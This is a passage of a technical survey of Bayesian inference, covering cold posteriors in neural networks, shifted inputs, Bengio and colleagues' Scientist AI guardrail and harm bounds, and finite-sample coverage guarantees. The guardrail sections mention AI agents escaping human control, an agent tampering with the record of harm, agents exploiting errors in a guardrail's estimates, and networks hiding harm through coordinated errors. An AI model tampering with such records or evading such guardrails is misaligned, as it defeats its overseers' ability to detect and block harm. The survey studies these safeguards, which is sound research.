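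Nguyen and colleagues tested their fixed prior on two functions, with 50 simulated data sets for each sample size. With 4,096 observations and noise of variance 1, the mean squared error was 0.0041 for the smoother function and 0.0060 for the rougher one. The root-mean-square error for the smoother function, 0.064, is far smaller than the constants in the proof would suggest. Changing the prior on the width altered the average error by less than 10%. To make the computation possible, they restricted the width to 64 units, so the computed posteriors are not exactly those in the theorem.

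### Cold posteriors

Computing the posterior of a network with hundreds of thousands of weights is much harder. Florian Wenzel and colleagues tried it in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), using a Monte Carlo method that draws weights approximately from the posterior and processes the data in small batches. Their networks included a 20-layer image classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a classifier for film reviews. Averaging predictions over the posterior gave worse results than training a single network in the usual way. The averaged predictions improved when Wenzel and colleagues made the posterior more concentrated than Bayes' rule allows.

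This became known as the cold-posterior effect. As *Priors Matter* (2025) defines it, a cold posterior raises the whole product of prior and likelihood to a power greater than one:

cold posterior(θ) ∝ [prior(θ) × likelihood(θ)]^(1/T), with temperature T below 1

For the coin with 700 heads in 1,000 tosses and a uniform prior, setting T = 1/2 has the same effect as observing 1,400 heads in 2,000 tosses. The 95% credible interval narrows from 0.671–0.728 to 0.680–0.720. SafeBayes makes the opposite correction, since its learning rates are at most one. Its correction helps when the likelihood overstates the information in each observation, as in the regression with exact points, while T below one helps when the likelihood understates it.

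Laurence Aitchison argued in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* that the usual likelihood understates the information in image data sets because people have curated them. Suppose three people label each picture and the data set keeps only the pictures they agree on. If a network gives the label "dog" a probability of 0.8, three independent labellers all choose it with probability 0.8³, or about 0.51. The right likelihood for an agreed label is therefore the cube of the usual one, and a cold posterior with T = 1/3 uses this cube.

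Data augmentation could have a similar effect. Programmers often add shifted or mirrored copies of each picture to improve training, and the program uses one random copy at a time. With ten copies, this on average raises the likelihood of each copy to the power of one tenth. A temperature of 1/10 would correct the undercounting if the copies carried independent information, but they are largely redundant, so the right power is unclear.

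Pavel Izmailov and colleagues tested this explanation in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021). They used 512 specialised processors to run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a more accurate sampling method that uses the full data set at every step. Without data augmentation, the ordinary posterior predicted about as well as any colder one, and better than standard training. They concluded that the effect was largely an artefact of augmentation.

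Later work complicates that conclusion. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2022 argument that the effect depends on the network's architecture and that data augmentation does not remove it for all models. The paper treats both the approximate computation and the choice of prior as open to question.

The prior is a plausible cause. Wenzel and colleagues drew weights from their standard normal prior and found that the resulting network usually put nearly all images in the same class. Few people would expect this of an image classifier, although the prior looks harmless for each weight alone. Lowering the temperature T below 1 also changes the prior, because raising a standard normal density to the power 1/T reduces its variance from 1 to T. An improvement at low temperature therefore does not by itself show that the likelihood is wrong.

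*Priors Matter* provides evidence from a different setting, in which a program learns to play simplified Atari games by Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each possible action. Colder posteriors performed better, averaged over 50 runs at each of five temperatures. Aitchison's explanation does not apply here because the program learns from its own play, without human labellers. But the setting departs from the model in other ways, since Q-learning treats targets computed from its own earlier estimates as if they were noisy observations.

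*Priors Matter* also cites a theorem that tempering does not affect predictions under certain conditions, including a large sample. For the coin, T = 1/2 changes the predicted probability of heads only from 0.6996 to 0.6998. Networks with more weights than observations are far from meeting the large-sample condition, and the prior, the augmentation and the assumed noise can all change their predictions. No single explanation accounts for all the experiments. *Priors Matter* notes that a cold posterior understates uncertainty by design, so better predictions at low temperature do not make its credible intervals trustworthy.

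### Shifted inputs

Izmailov and colleagues found in accurate Monte Carlo runs that a Bayesian average over many networks could be less accurate than a single network trained in the usual way when pictures had added noise or other corruptions, although it was better on clean pictures. This contradicts the common advice to use Bayesian networks for unfamiliar inputs because averaging over many plausible networks should make predictions more cautious.

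They explained this in a second paper, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021). In pictures of handwritten digits, for example, some pixels near the edge are black in every training picture, so their input value is always zero. The weights on these pixels have no effect on the likelihood, so their posterior is the same as their prior. Suppose a hidden unit has 100 such weights with standard normal priors, and noise in a new picture raises each of these pixels to 0.3. This adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 to the unit's input, which can easily exceed the signal from the digit. Choosing the single most probable set of weights avoids the problem, because it sets the unused weights to zero, where their prior density is highest.

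The same thing happens when the training inputs always satisfy some linear relation. If two inputs are always equal, the data determine only the sum of their weights, and the difference between the weights keeps its prior distribution. That difference affects the prediction when a new example has different values for the two inputs.

Heavy-tailed priors can make this worse. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a hidden unit may be inactive at every observed input, so its weights keep their prior distribution. If that prior is Cauchy, the average prediction at an input that activates the unit may not exist, because a Cauchy distribution has no mean. They therefore cut off each sampled function at a limit estimated from the data, which keeps the average finite, although it can still be wrong.

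This is consistent with the contraction theorems, which concern errors on inputs from the same distribution as the training data. Izmailov and colleagues proposed priors that give weights little variance in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. The posterior predictions then depend little on changes in those directions. This helps when such changes are only noise, as with the black pixels, but not when they carry information needed for prediction.

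## The Bayesian harm bound proposed for safe AI

One proposal for making advanced AI safe relies on the posterior of an extremely flexible model. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents, which plan and act to achieve goals, could escape human control. As an alternative, they propose Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict events without trying to influence them. Yoshua Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop it, according to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*.

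A Scientist AI has a world model, which generates theories that explain the data, and an inference machine, which answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and give a proposed action a 1%, 5% and 60% chance of causing harm. The averaged probability of harm is 7.7%. Scientists could use such a system for research, and it could act as a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions by AI agents.

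### What the proposal claims for the posterior

The inference machine would be a neural network that approximates the posterior. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, an outside review, describes a long-term plan to train both parts from scratch, possibly with GFlowNets, a method that trains a network to sample and weight theories. Bengio and colleagues say that the training objective has a single optimal solution, which the network approaches as computing power increases. They therefore expect more computing power to make a Scientist AI safer and more accurate, whereas they think it makes current systems more prone to deception.

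Bengio's blog post *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* adds that this convergence needs unlimited computing power but not unlimited data. That is true of the network's convergence to the posterior, but how close the posterior is to the truth depends on the data, the prior and the model. If the posterior is wrong, more computing power brings the network closer to the wrong answer.

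Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) are more explicit about this in the main later statement, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They call the posterior "honest" because its answers depend only on the prior, the model and the data, not on any preference about the answers' consequences. They accept that it can still be wrong if the model is misspecified, the data are insufficient or the prior is bad, and they say their theorems do not settle whether it identifies the relevant hazards.

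Their framework requires realisability, which means that at least one causal model in the class must reproduce the true distribution exactly, including how the data were selected. The prior must also give every causal model positive probability. They support the first requirement by noting that programs of unlimited length can express every known scientific model. But known scientific models are approximations, so a class that can express all of them may still not contain an exactly correct model.

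### The bound for independent data

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues ask how a guardrail could limit the true probability of harm when the true theory is unknown. The final version appeared in 2025 at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

One of the theories is assumed to be correct, but which one is unknown. Relying on what most of the theories predict could miss a danger that only the correct one predicts. Using the most pessimistic theory's estimate would be safe, but some of the theories may be very implausible. The bounds therefore use the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

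The first bound assumes independent observations from a true theory that belongs to a countable list and has positive prior probability. Doob's theorem then implies that the posterior probability of the true theory tends to one, so from some sample size onwards it is higher than that of any other theory.

The guardrail selects the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability. In the example with three theories, the products are 0.007, 0.01 and 0.06, so it selects the third theory and reports a 60% chance of harm. The proof takes two steps:

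- The selected theory's product is at least as large as the truth's, because the guardrail chose the largest one.
- Once the truth has the largest weight, the selected theory's weight is no larger than the truth's, so its harm probability must be at least as high.

Before that point the bound can fail. Suppose the true theory has a posterior weight of 0.02 and puts the action's chance of harm at 60%, while a false theory has a weight of 0.98 and puts it at 5%. Multiplying each weight by its chance of harm gives 0.012 for the true theory and 0.049 for the false one, so the guardrail uses the false theory and reports 5% instead of 60%. The theorem does not give the number of observations needed for the true theory to lead.

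### The bound for dependent data

An AI agent's observations depend on its earlier actions, so they are not independent. The truth may then never gain most of the posterior weight, because a false theory can differ from it early on and make the same predictions afterwards. Bengio and colleagues instead prove that the truth is unlikely ever to lose too much weight. With probability at least 1 − δ,

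posterior(truth) ≥ δ × prior(truth) at all times

If the truth has a prior probability of 0.1 and δ is 0.01, its posterior probability stays above 0.001 forever with probability at least 99%.

The proof uses the fact that, when the true theory generates the data, a false theory's likelihood divided by the true theory's does not rise on average. One divided by the posterior probability of the true theory is a weighted sum of these ratios, so it does not rise on average either. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a positive quantity that does not rise on average has at most a probability of δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare this quantity to a share price. If the price had a probability greater than δ of multiplying by 1/δ, buying the share would make money on average.

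No higher floor is possible in general. Suppose a false theory assigns probability 1 to the first observation being a 1, the true theory assigns it probability δ, and both model all later observations as fair coin tosses. If the first observation is a 1, the true theory's posterior weight drops to about δ times its prior weight (when that prior is small) and stays there.

The floor implies that the true harm probability is at most the largest product of a theory's posterior weight and its harm probability, divided by δ × prior(truth). This bound is often useless. In the example with three theories, the largest product is 0.06, and dividing it by 0.001 gives 60, far above the maximum probability of 1.

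The stronger bound is the highest harm probability given by any theory in a cautious set. To form the set, the guardrail ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each theory whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is below δ × prior(truth), the truth remains in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. While the truth is in the set, the bound is at least as high as the true harm probability. In the example, α = 0.2 keeps the first two theories and gives a bound of 5%, while α = 0.05 keeps all three and gives a bound of 60%.

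The bound can also help when an agent might tamper with the record of harm. One theory may predict actual harm, while another predicts only what the record will show. They agree as long as the record is accurate, so the data cannot tell them apart. With a small enough α, the set is likely to contain both. If the true theory treats tampering as harmful, the guardrail can then block the first attempt.

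### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions with unknown average rewards. Each action has ten yes-or-no features that the agent can see. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features count, and an action's average reward is the number of its features that count. Each reward also includes normal noise with variance 1. The prior gives equal probability to all 1,024 possible lists. The agent updates its posterior after every reward and favours actions with high expected rewards.

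The bandit explodes and ends the episode if a reward exceeds a threshold of about 4.1, set at the expected average reward of the best action. An action with an average reward of 3 causes an explosion about 13% of the time, and one with an average of 2 about 1.7% of the time, so the actions with the highest average rewards are the most dangerous. Episodes last at most 25 steps, and the agent must stop if the guardrail rejects every action.

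Each guardrail rejects actions whose estimated harm probability exceeds a limit. The table gives the results over 10,000 episodes for several limits.

| Harm estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| True harm probability, which a real guardrail would not know | Almost no explosions with low limits, many with a limit of 10% |
| Posterior average | No explosions with low limits, frequent ones with higher limits; usually less reward than with the true probability |
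| Bound for independent data | Very conservative, although its assumptions do not hold here |
| Cautious set, α near 0 | Rejects almost every action; few explosions and little reward |
| Cautious set, middling α | Similar to the posterior average, sometimes worse on both explosions and reward |
| Cautious set, α near 1 | Rejects few actions; frequent explosions |

A 10% limit is dangerous even with perfect knowledge, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each cause an explosion in 93% of episodes.

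The true list has a prior probability of 1/1,024, so the theorem gives a guarantee only when α is below about 0.001. At α = 0.0001, for example, the estimate must be at least as high as the true probability about 90% of the time. But when α is this small, the guardrail rejects almost everything. With larger values of α, the estimates were still too high more often than the theorem requires, but mostly for the less dangerous actions. When an action's true harm probability was 50% and α was large, the estimate was usually too low.

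The experiment meets the theorem's assumptions exactly, since the truth is one of 1,024 theories and a computer can calculate the posterior without approximation. It therefore shows how serious the drawbacks of the caution can be, but not what happens when the assumptions fail.

### Countable lists and the exact truth

The bound for independent data needs a countable list of theories because Doob's theorem allows exceptions to convergence, provided their combined prior probability is zero. On a countable list, no theory with positive prior probability can be an exception. Bengio and colleagues say that this argument fails for uncountable sets of theories. They call determining which truths the posterior then converges to "a delicate problem", citing Freedman (1963, 1965) and Diaconis and Freedman (1986).

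Positive prior probability on the exact truth matters more than having a countable list of theories. If the truth has positive prior probability, Doob's theorem applies even when the other theories form a continuum. A countable list is not enough if it contains only approximations to the truth, as in the small version of Freedman's infinite die.

Computer programs form a countable list, so the 2026 framework can give each one positive probability. But no finite program can generate a physical constant with infinitely many unpredictable digits. If the world contains such a constant, the list can include ever better approximations, but not the exact truth. The truth then has prior probability zero, so the lower bound on its posterior weight, which is δ times that prior, is also zero.

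### When the truth is missing

Bengio and colleagues remark that the convergence result for independent data also works in practice when the true theory is not among those considered, if the theories closest to it in KL divergence take its place. The combined posterior probability of these closest theories should then tend to one. Bengio and colleagues do not prove this, and the posterior probabilities of the individual closest theories may never settle, as when a fair coin is modelled with two equally wrong biases.

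The remark is correct for finitely many theories, by the law of large numbers, but Grünwald and Langford's classification example is a counterexample when there are infinitely many. In that example, the odds against the good classifier reached about 10^30 to 1, so a cautious set with α = 0.001 would exclude it.

The remark therefore needs an extra condition. It is enough that the closest theory has positive prior probability and that, under the true distribution, the expected likelihood ratio of every other theory to it is at most 1. Multiplying each theory's ratio by the true density then gives functions that act like a list of theories that includes the truth, so the original proof applies. If any of these functions has a total below one, we can assign the missing probability to an extra outcome that never occurs. For dependent data, the condition must hold at every step, given the past.

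Grünwald and Langford's example violates this condition. If the good classifier's mistakes are equally common on easy and hard examples, a bad classifier with an assumed error rate of zero has an expected likelihood ratio of 1.4 per example relative to the closest distribution. Limiting the number of wrong theories or using a smaller learning rate can also restore convergence.

Even then, the bound would apply to the probability of harm under the closest theory, which may be much lower than the true probability. Suppose each observation includes a fair coin toss, and 1% of observations also record the result of a risky action that causes harm 10% of the time. Theory A is right about the coin but gives the action a 0.1% chance of harm. Theory B is right about the harm but gives the coin a 70% chance of heads. Theory A is closer to the truth, with a KL divergence of 0.004 compared with 0.087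 for theory B. After 1,000 observations, the odds in favour of theory A are typically around 10^36 to 1, and the guardrail's estimate of the chance of harm is 0.1%. The bound is safe only if the closest theory also doesn't underestimate the probability of harm.

### The cost of a small prior probability

To choose α, the designer needs a lower limit on the prior probability of the unknown truth. The 2026 paper suggests a prior that favours theories with short descriptions, which might give a 1,000-bit theory a probability of about 2^−1000, or 9 × 10^−302. With δ = 0.01, α must then be below 9 × 10^−304, so the cautious set must include theories with relative weights as low as about 10^−303. A thousand bits encodes only 125 characters of ordinary text, and a theory of the whole world would presumably be much longer.

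A set this large includes any theory that fits the data as well as the leading theory and needs up to about 1,006 more bits. Suppose a rival theory copies the leading theory but uses another 100 bits to add that one particular action causes harm half the time. The guardrail can exclude this rival only after about 900 harmless trials of the action, or roughly 63,000 if the rival gives the action a 1% chance of harm instead.

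For dependent data, a theory can also predict that an action is harmless until tomorrow and always harmful afterwards. Past trials can't count against this theory, and specifying the date adds only a few bits to its description. The set would include such a theory for almost any action that is simple to describe, so the bound would be close to 100% for all these actions. The guarantee would still hold, but the guardrail would block nearly everything.

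This is less of a problem for prediction. *AI and World Models* quotes the 2025 proposal's claim that the length of the leading theories determines how much real-world information the system needs. A thousand bits of evidence is not much data. But enough evidence to predict well on average does not rule out every theory in which the next action is catastrophic.

### The guardrail in the 2026 paper

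Bengio and colleagues' 2026 guardrail uses a different rule. It withholds an answer if the network predicts that releasing it, compared with giving no answer, would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount. This prediction approximates the posterior average (7.7% in the example with three theories) rather than the most pessimistic theory's estimate (60%). The averaged rule is much easier to compute and less cautious, but the earlier harm bounds do not cover it.

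The paper's main theorem concerns a different danger, that training might produce a network that hides harm through many coordinated errors. It shows that the probability of this is at most the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous networks among untrained networks with similar training loss, and the factor by which training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that the share should be small because serious harm would take a rare, coordinated pattern of errors, and that the factor should be small because training never rewards a network for the effects of its answers. They cannot calculate either number directly.

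The theorem also uses the posterior to decide which networks are dangerous. If the posterior misses a hazard, a network that makes the same mistake can count as safe. Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantee is relative to the posterior, not the true distribution. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the result as a formal safety case under stated conditions. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Bengio had already told Fortune he was convinced people could build AI without hidden goals.

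### Criticism and open problems

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a guardrail cannot reliably block all harmful prompts to a more powerful AI. It also questions why anyone would use the untrusted AI if the guardrail were just as capable. *AI Safety* (2026) is more favourable and treats Scientist AI as one component that needs independent verification and operational controls.

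The harm-bound paper lists six open problems:

- limiting how far the guardrail overestimates harm
- estimating the posterior efficiently
- finding a cautious but plausible theory quickly enough to check each action
- using partial explanations, since a complete theory of the data would be too large
- turning a description of harm in ordinary language into something with a probability
- correcting for errors in the learned estimates, which an agent might exploit

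For the first problem, Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) develops a related idea. Its agent has a very broad Bayesian prior and hands control to a trusted mentor when it is uncertain enough that acting seems risky. The paper proves that the agent's average performance eventually matches that of the best mentor. It also proves that the agent's own plans do not cause any given event with a simple description unless a mentor has already caused that event. A version that a computer could run remains future work.

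Partial explanations could remove the need for a single theory that is right about everything. Bengio and colleagues suggest bounds based on cautious "stories" about what might go wrong, similar to the ones people use when considering a risky decision, but they do not derive any such bounds.

The second and last problems are especially hard for the cautious set. Its guarantee requires an exact ranking of the theories, including those with tiny weights. A network could match the posterior to within one part in a billion in total variation and still omit every theory with a weight of 10^−303. Sampling theories from the exact posterior would not help either, because finding one with that weight would take around 10^303 draws.

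## Whether limit theorems can certify a world model trained on finite data

A consistency theorem guarantees that the posterior will eventually get close to the truth, but it usually doesn't say how much data that will take. Anyone who must approve a world model after a fixed amount of training needs to know this. In the harm-bound results, for example, the true theory eventually gets the largest weight, but nobody can calculate the required sample size beforehand.

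### Two worlds with the same past

Suppose a machine has displayed a 1 for each of its first million readings. In world A, it will display 1s forever. In world B, it displays a million 1s and then only 0s. The readings so far have probability one in both worlds, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds. If the odds were 999 to 1 in favour of A before the first reading, they are the same after the millionth.

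The posterior is consistent in both worlds. If B is true, the next reading is 0, the probability of A drops to zero, and the posterior is correct from then on. But just before that reading, the posterior probability of another 1 was 99.9%. If the prior includes a world for every possible switching time, the number of observations needed for a given accuracy depends on the unknown switching time and has no upper limit. Statisticians call this non-uniform convergence.

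For a coin, however, we can state the accuracy of the posterior mean in advance. After 10,000 independent tosses, the observed share of heads is within 0.0136 of the true chance with probability at least 95%, whatever that chance is. Under a uniform prior, the posterior mean is within 0.0001 of the observed share. In *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007) contrast such simple models with a universal prior, which gives weight to every computable distribution. They write that no useful statement about accuracy at a particular time is possible with that prior.

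Independent observations can also leave the odds between two hypotheses almost unchanged. Suppose one hypothesis predicts that a hazard occurs in one of every ten million observations, and another predicts that it never occurs. A million harmless observations reduce the odds in favor of the first hypothesis by less than 10%.

In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) considers a multiplication program that looks up its answers in a huge table of unknown origin. He argues that because the prior probability that the whole table is correct might be extremely small, no finite number of passed tests brings the posterior probability near one. That claim is too strong if the prior is known to be positive, its value is known, and any faulty table would often fail the tests. But if the prior is unknown, nobody can say in advance how many tests are enough.

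### A limit on total error

Barron's limit on cumulative log-loss, introduced with hypercompression, does hold at every sample size. For a truth with prior weight w, it gives

total log-loss of Bayesian prediction − total log-loss of the truth ≤ ln(1/w)

This holds for every data sequence, so it also holds on average over the sequences that the truth generates. The observations need not be independent. Hutter (2007) derives convergence from this bound in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*. The expected excess loss at each observation is a KL divergence, so it can't be negative, and since these losses have a finite sum, they must tend to zero. At most ln(1/w)/ε of them can exceed ε.

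In the machine example, world B has a prior weight of 0.001, so the excess loss can total at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If B is true, the excess loss is zero for the first million readings, and the full 6.9 comes at the next reading.

Under a prior that favours short descriptions, a true hypothesis that takes one million bits to describe might have a weight of 2^−1,000,000. The limit on total excess loss is then about 693,000 nats, the units of log-loss with natural logarithms. If every question has a definite yes-or-no answer, at most a million predictions can give the right answer a probability of one half or less. Over a billion predictions, the average excess loss is below 0.0007 nats.

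The bound doesn't determine when the losses occur or on which questions. Giving a probability of 0.1% to a harmful outcome that then happens adds 6.9 nats to the loss, so the bound allows about 100,000 such errors. Predictions that nobody checks add nothing to the loss. For example, if a guardrail blocks an action, the data never include the action's result, so a mistaken forecast of that result isn't counted.

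Hutter notes that total bounds "give no guarantee on the next instance". For independent draws he gives a stronger result, that the expected squared Hellinger error of the nth prediction is at most a constant times ln(1/w)/n. For computable sequences in general, his bound on a single prediction is weak. After n ones in a row, the universal prior assigns a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)) to the next symbol being 0, where K(n) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs n. This probability is tiny for most large n but jumps at numbers with short descriptions. A universal predictor would therefore give doomsday a higher probability on day 2^20 than on a typical day nearby. Hutter finds this odd but not absurd, since people did expect software failures on 1 January 2000.

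Data already seen can lower the limit on future excess loss. After any set of observations, that limit is ln(1/v), where v is the true hypothesis's current posterior weight. If the leading hypothesis has a weight of 99% and is true, at most about 0.01 nats remain. If a rival with a weight of 10^−300 is true instead, up to 691 nats remain. The observer knows the weights but not which hypothesis is true, and so can't tell which limit applies.

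Chernov and colleagues illustrate the potential gain with a sequence that repeats one complicated image of 512 by 512 pixels. The original bound allows about 6.3 million errors, one for each bit in the image, although a sensible forecaster would expect a repeat after seeing a few copies. Their bound replaces the length of the truth's description with its length given the data so far, plus a term for the number of observations. After one image, the bound falls to a small constant. But no algorithm can compute these description lengths in general, so a developer can't use the bound to calculate how much error is still to come.

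### Credible sets that miss the truth

By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior's spread provides the missing error estimate in smooth models with finitely many parameters. Freedman (1999), in *On the Bernstein–von Mises Theorem with Infinite-Dimensional Parameters*, shows by example that this fails even in the simplest infinite-dimensional models.

We can see why in the white noise model from earlier, where each coefficient is observed with error variance 1/n. Let n again be 10,000, and give the k-th coefficient a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1/k². The 95% credible ball contains every function within a certain distance of the posterior mean.

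| True k-th coefficient | Typical squared distance from the posterior mean | Squared radius of the credible ball | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0078 | 0.0178 | Almost 100% |
| 1/k | 0.0157 | 0.0178 | About 96% |
| 1.41/k | 0.0235 | 0.0178 | Almost 0% |

The squared distance sums small errors in many coefficients, so its random variations largely cancel. Under the posterior, it lies between about 0.013 and 0.018 with 95% probability. Slightly larger true coefficients increase the bias in all the estimates and put the truth outside the ball. The posterior is consistent in all three cases, because the distances shrink to zero as n grows. But the ball shrinks at the same rate, and in the last case more data makes coverage worse.

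Cox (1993), in *An Analysis of Bayesian Inference for Nonparametric Regression*, found that poor coverage can occur even when the true function is drawn from the prior. Coverage tends to exceed the stated level, but with prior probability one it falls below any given positive number at infinitely many sample sizes. The bias fluctuates as the sample grows, and over infinitely many sample sizes even extreme fluctuations occur. Such low coverage may matter little in practice, since in the white noise example, coverage below 5% would require a squared bias about nine standard deviations above its prior average.

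One remedy is to multiply the radius of the ball by a constant. A factor of 1.2 would be enough for the last row of the table, but larger coefficients need a larger factor. Nickl (2014), in *Discussion of "Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets"*, objects that in applications nobody knows which factor to choose. He and Ismaël Castillo instead change the shape of the credible set by giving less weight to later coefficients, which makes the coverage exactly 95% in the limit.

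### Unknown smoothness

A prior that is rougher than the truth also gives good coverage, as in the first row of the table, but it makes the estimate less accurate, and the true smoothness is unknown. Empirical Bayes, a common approach, estimates the smoothness from the data. The k-th coefficient gets a prior variance of k^(−1 − 2α), and the statistician chooses the smoothness α that maximizes the evidence. The resulting posterior contracts at nearly the best possible rate for a wide range of smoothness levels.

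Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2013), in *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets*, show that credible balls can almost always miss the truth when the prior's smoothness, α, is chosen by maximizing the evidence. Suppose the true coefficients are 1/k, except that the 10th to the 99th are zero. With n = 10,000, each coefficient after the gap is no larger than the noise, so the function looks smoother than it is. The evidence is highest when α is about 0.9, although 0.5 would match the rate at which the nonzero coefficients fall. The credible ball then has a squared radius of about 0.004, but the truth is at a squared distance of about 0.012 from its center. The paper uses infinitely many gaps of increasing width, so coverage tends to zero along a sequence of increasing sample sizes.

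No method, Bayesian or not, can avoid this problem completely. Nickl explains that a confidence set that always covers the truth, and is also small whenever the truth is smooth, could be used to test whether the truth is smooth, and no reliable test of this exists over the full range of functions. In the example, though, a direct check could expose the gap, because the squared observations from the 100th to the 199th coefficient together exceed their expected noise level by about 3.6 standard deviations. Such checks allow confidence balls to adapt to smoothness levels between some α and 2α, if the statistician knows α and a bound on the size of the function. Confidence bands, which must contain the curve at every point, sometimes cannot adapt even to two smoothness levels.

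Szabó and colleagues therefore exclude some truths. Their "polished tail" condition requires that, for every N above some fixed number,

sum of squared coefficients from N onwards ≤ L₀ × sum of squared coefficients from N to ρN

where L₀ and ρ are constants. The condition rules out ever wider gaps. For all truths that meet it, the coverage of a suitably enlarged credible ball tends to one. The excluded truths have probability zero under each of the priors and form a small set in a topological sense.

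The condition concerns the coefficients that we cannot yet estimate from the data. *Honest adaptive confidence bands and self-similar functions* (2011) explains why a similar assumption is needed. A bound on the estimate's bias depends on how smooth the function is at small scales, which we can't observe. If the function is similar at all scales, we can infer its fine detail from the scales we do observe. In a technical sense, most functions meet this condition, but no finite data set can confirm that a particular function does.

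Nickl considers the polished tail condition stronger than necessary, because other methods allow longer gaps. *A sharp adaptive confidence ball for self-similar functions* (2014) confirms this, but adds that the empirical Bayes method needs the stronger condition. In *Rejoinder to discussions of "Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets"*, Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2015) prove that the fully Bayesian version, which puts a prior on the smoothness, succeeds and fails in the same way as the empirical Bayes method. Other discussants objected that the condition depends on which basis functions the coefficients refer to. Szabó and colleagues reply that whether a truth is well behaved depends on the method. They also doubt that Castillo and Nickl's sets solve the problem, because the new shape effectively removes the bias from consideration. *Asymptotic frequentist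 coverage properties of Bayesian credible sets for sieve priors* (2016) extends the analysis to other priors, but still calls it an open question how far we can trust credible sets in such models.

In simulations, the empirical Bayes method often works well. Low and Ma (2015), in *Discussion of "Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets"*, built bands from 2,000 posterior draws for five test functions. For four of them, the band contained the entire function in 93% to 99% of samples. The fifth was flat except for a narrow spike, and with 1,024 observations the band contained all of it in only 55% of samples. The band usually missed the function on at most about 3% of the interval, which would be acceptable unless the user needed to know about the spike. A non-Bayesian band designed for this kind of problem contained the whole function in 91% of samples with 1,024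 observations, but in only 30% with 8,192.

### Guarantees that do not need a true hypothesis

Some methods give finite-sample guarantees even if every hypothesis is wrong. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, limit the future loss of a predictor drawn at random from some distribution Q. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) For n independent examples and a loss between 0 and 1, a standard version states that, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every Q at once,

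average future loss ≤ average observed loss + √[(KL(Q, prior) + ln(2√n/δ)) ÷ (2n)]

The prior must not depend on the data, but Q can be any distribution, including the posterior. If Q puts all its weight on one hypothesis whose prior weight is 2^−1,000,000, the penalty is 0.59 with a million examples, 0.059 with a hundred million and 0.006 with ten billion. A classifier that fits by luck therefore gets a poor guarantee, as with the Occam's razor bound.

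The guarantee covers the average over examples like those in the data. Suppose a predictor is always wrong on one kind of input that makes up 0.1% of the examples. This raises its average loss by only 0.001, but if such inputs later make up half of all cases, its average loss is at least 0.5. If the distribution changes by v in total variation, the average loss can rise by up to v. For an entirely new kind of data, v is 1, so the guarantee no longer limits the loss.

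Conformal prediction, developed by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues, turns any model's predictions into sets that contain the true outcome with a guaranteed probability. For example, a statistician sets aside 999 examples, scores how badly the model predicts each one, and finds the 950th smallest score. The prediction set for a new case contains every outcome with a score no higher than that. If the new case and the 999 examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to take any rank among the thousand. The set therefore contains the true outcome at least 95% of the time, even if the model is poor.

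The coverage guarantee is also an average over cases. If an action causes harm in 1% of cases, a prediction set that always contains only "no harm" has 99% coverage but misses every harmful case. When the new case comes from a different distribution than the old examples, coverage can fall by as much as the total variation distance between the two distributions. Reweighting the old examples can correct for a known change, but not if none of them resembles the new case. Contraction theorems for neural networks have the same weakness on shifted inputs.

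A third approach is to replace the single posterior with a set of distributions and plan for the worst one. In *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, Van Oosten and Wang (2026) build such a set by distorting the posterior weights. In the previous section's example, averaging over three theories gave a 7.7% probability of harm. If the distortion can at most double each weight, the highest possible average is 14.4%.

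Van Oosten and Wang prove that their sets shrink to a single distribution if the posterior concentrates and the model is continuous in its parameters. This is reassuring if the posterior concentrates on the truth, but the sets would also shrink to a wrong distribution if the posterior concentrated there. Doubling the weights can't reveal a hazard that no theory in the posterior predicts. Van Oosten and Wang therefore treat misspecification separately, with a further adjustment based on KL divergence.

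In infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed for AI agents, each hypothesis is a set of distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, a hypothesis might require every odd-numbered toss of a coin to land heads and place no constraint on the even-numbered ones. An agent that can bet one pound at even odds on any toss could bet on heads for the odd-numbered tosses only and win an average of 50p per toss, whatever happens on the others. The true world need only satisfy one of these partial hypotheses, which is a much weaker condition than realisability.

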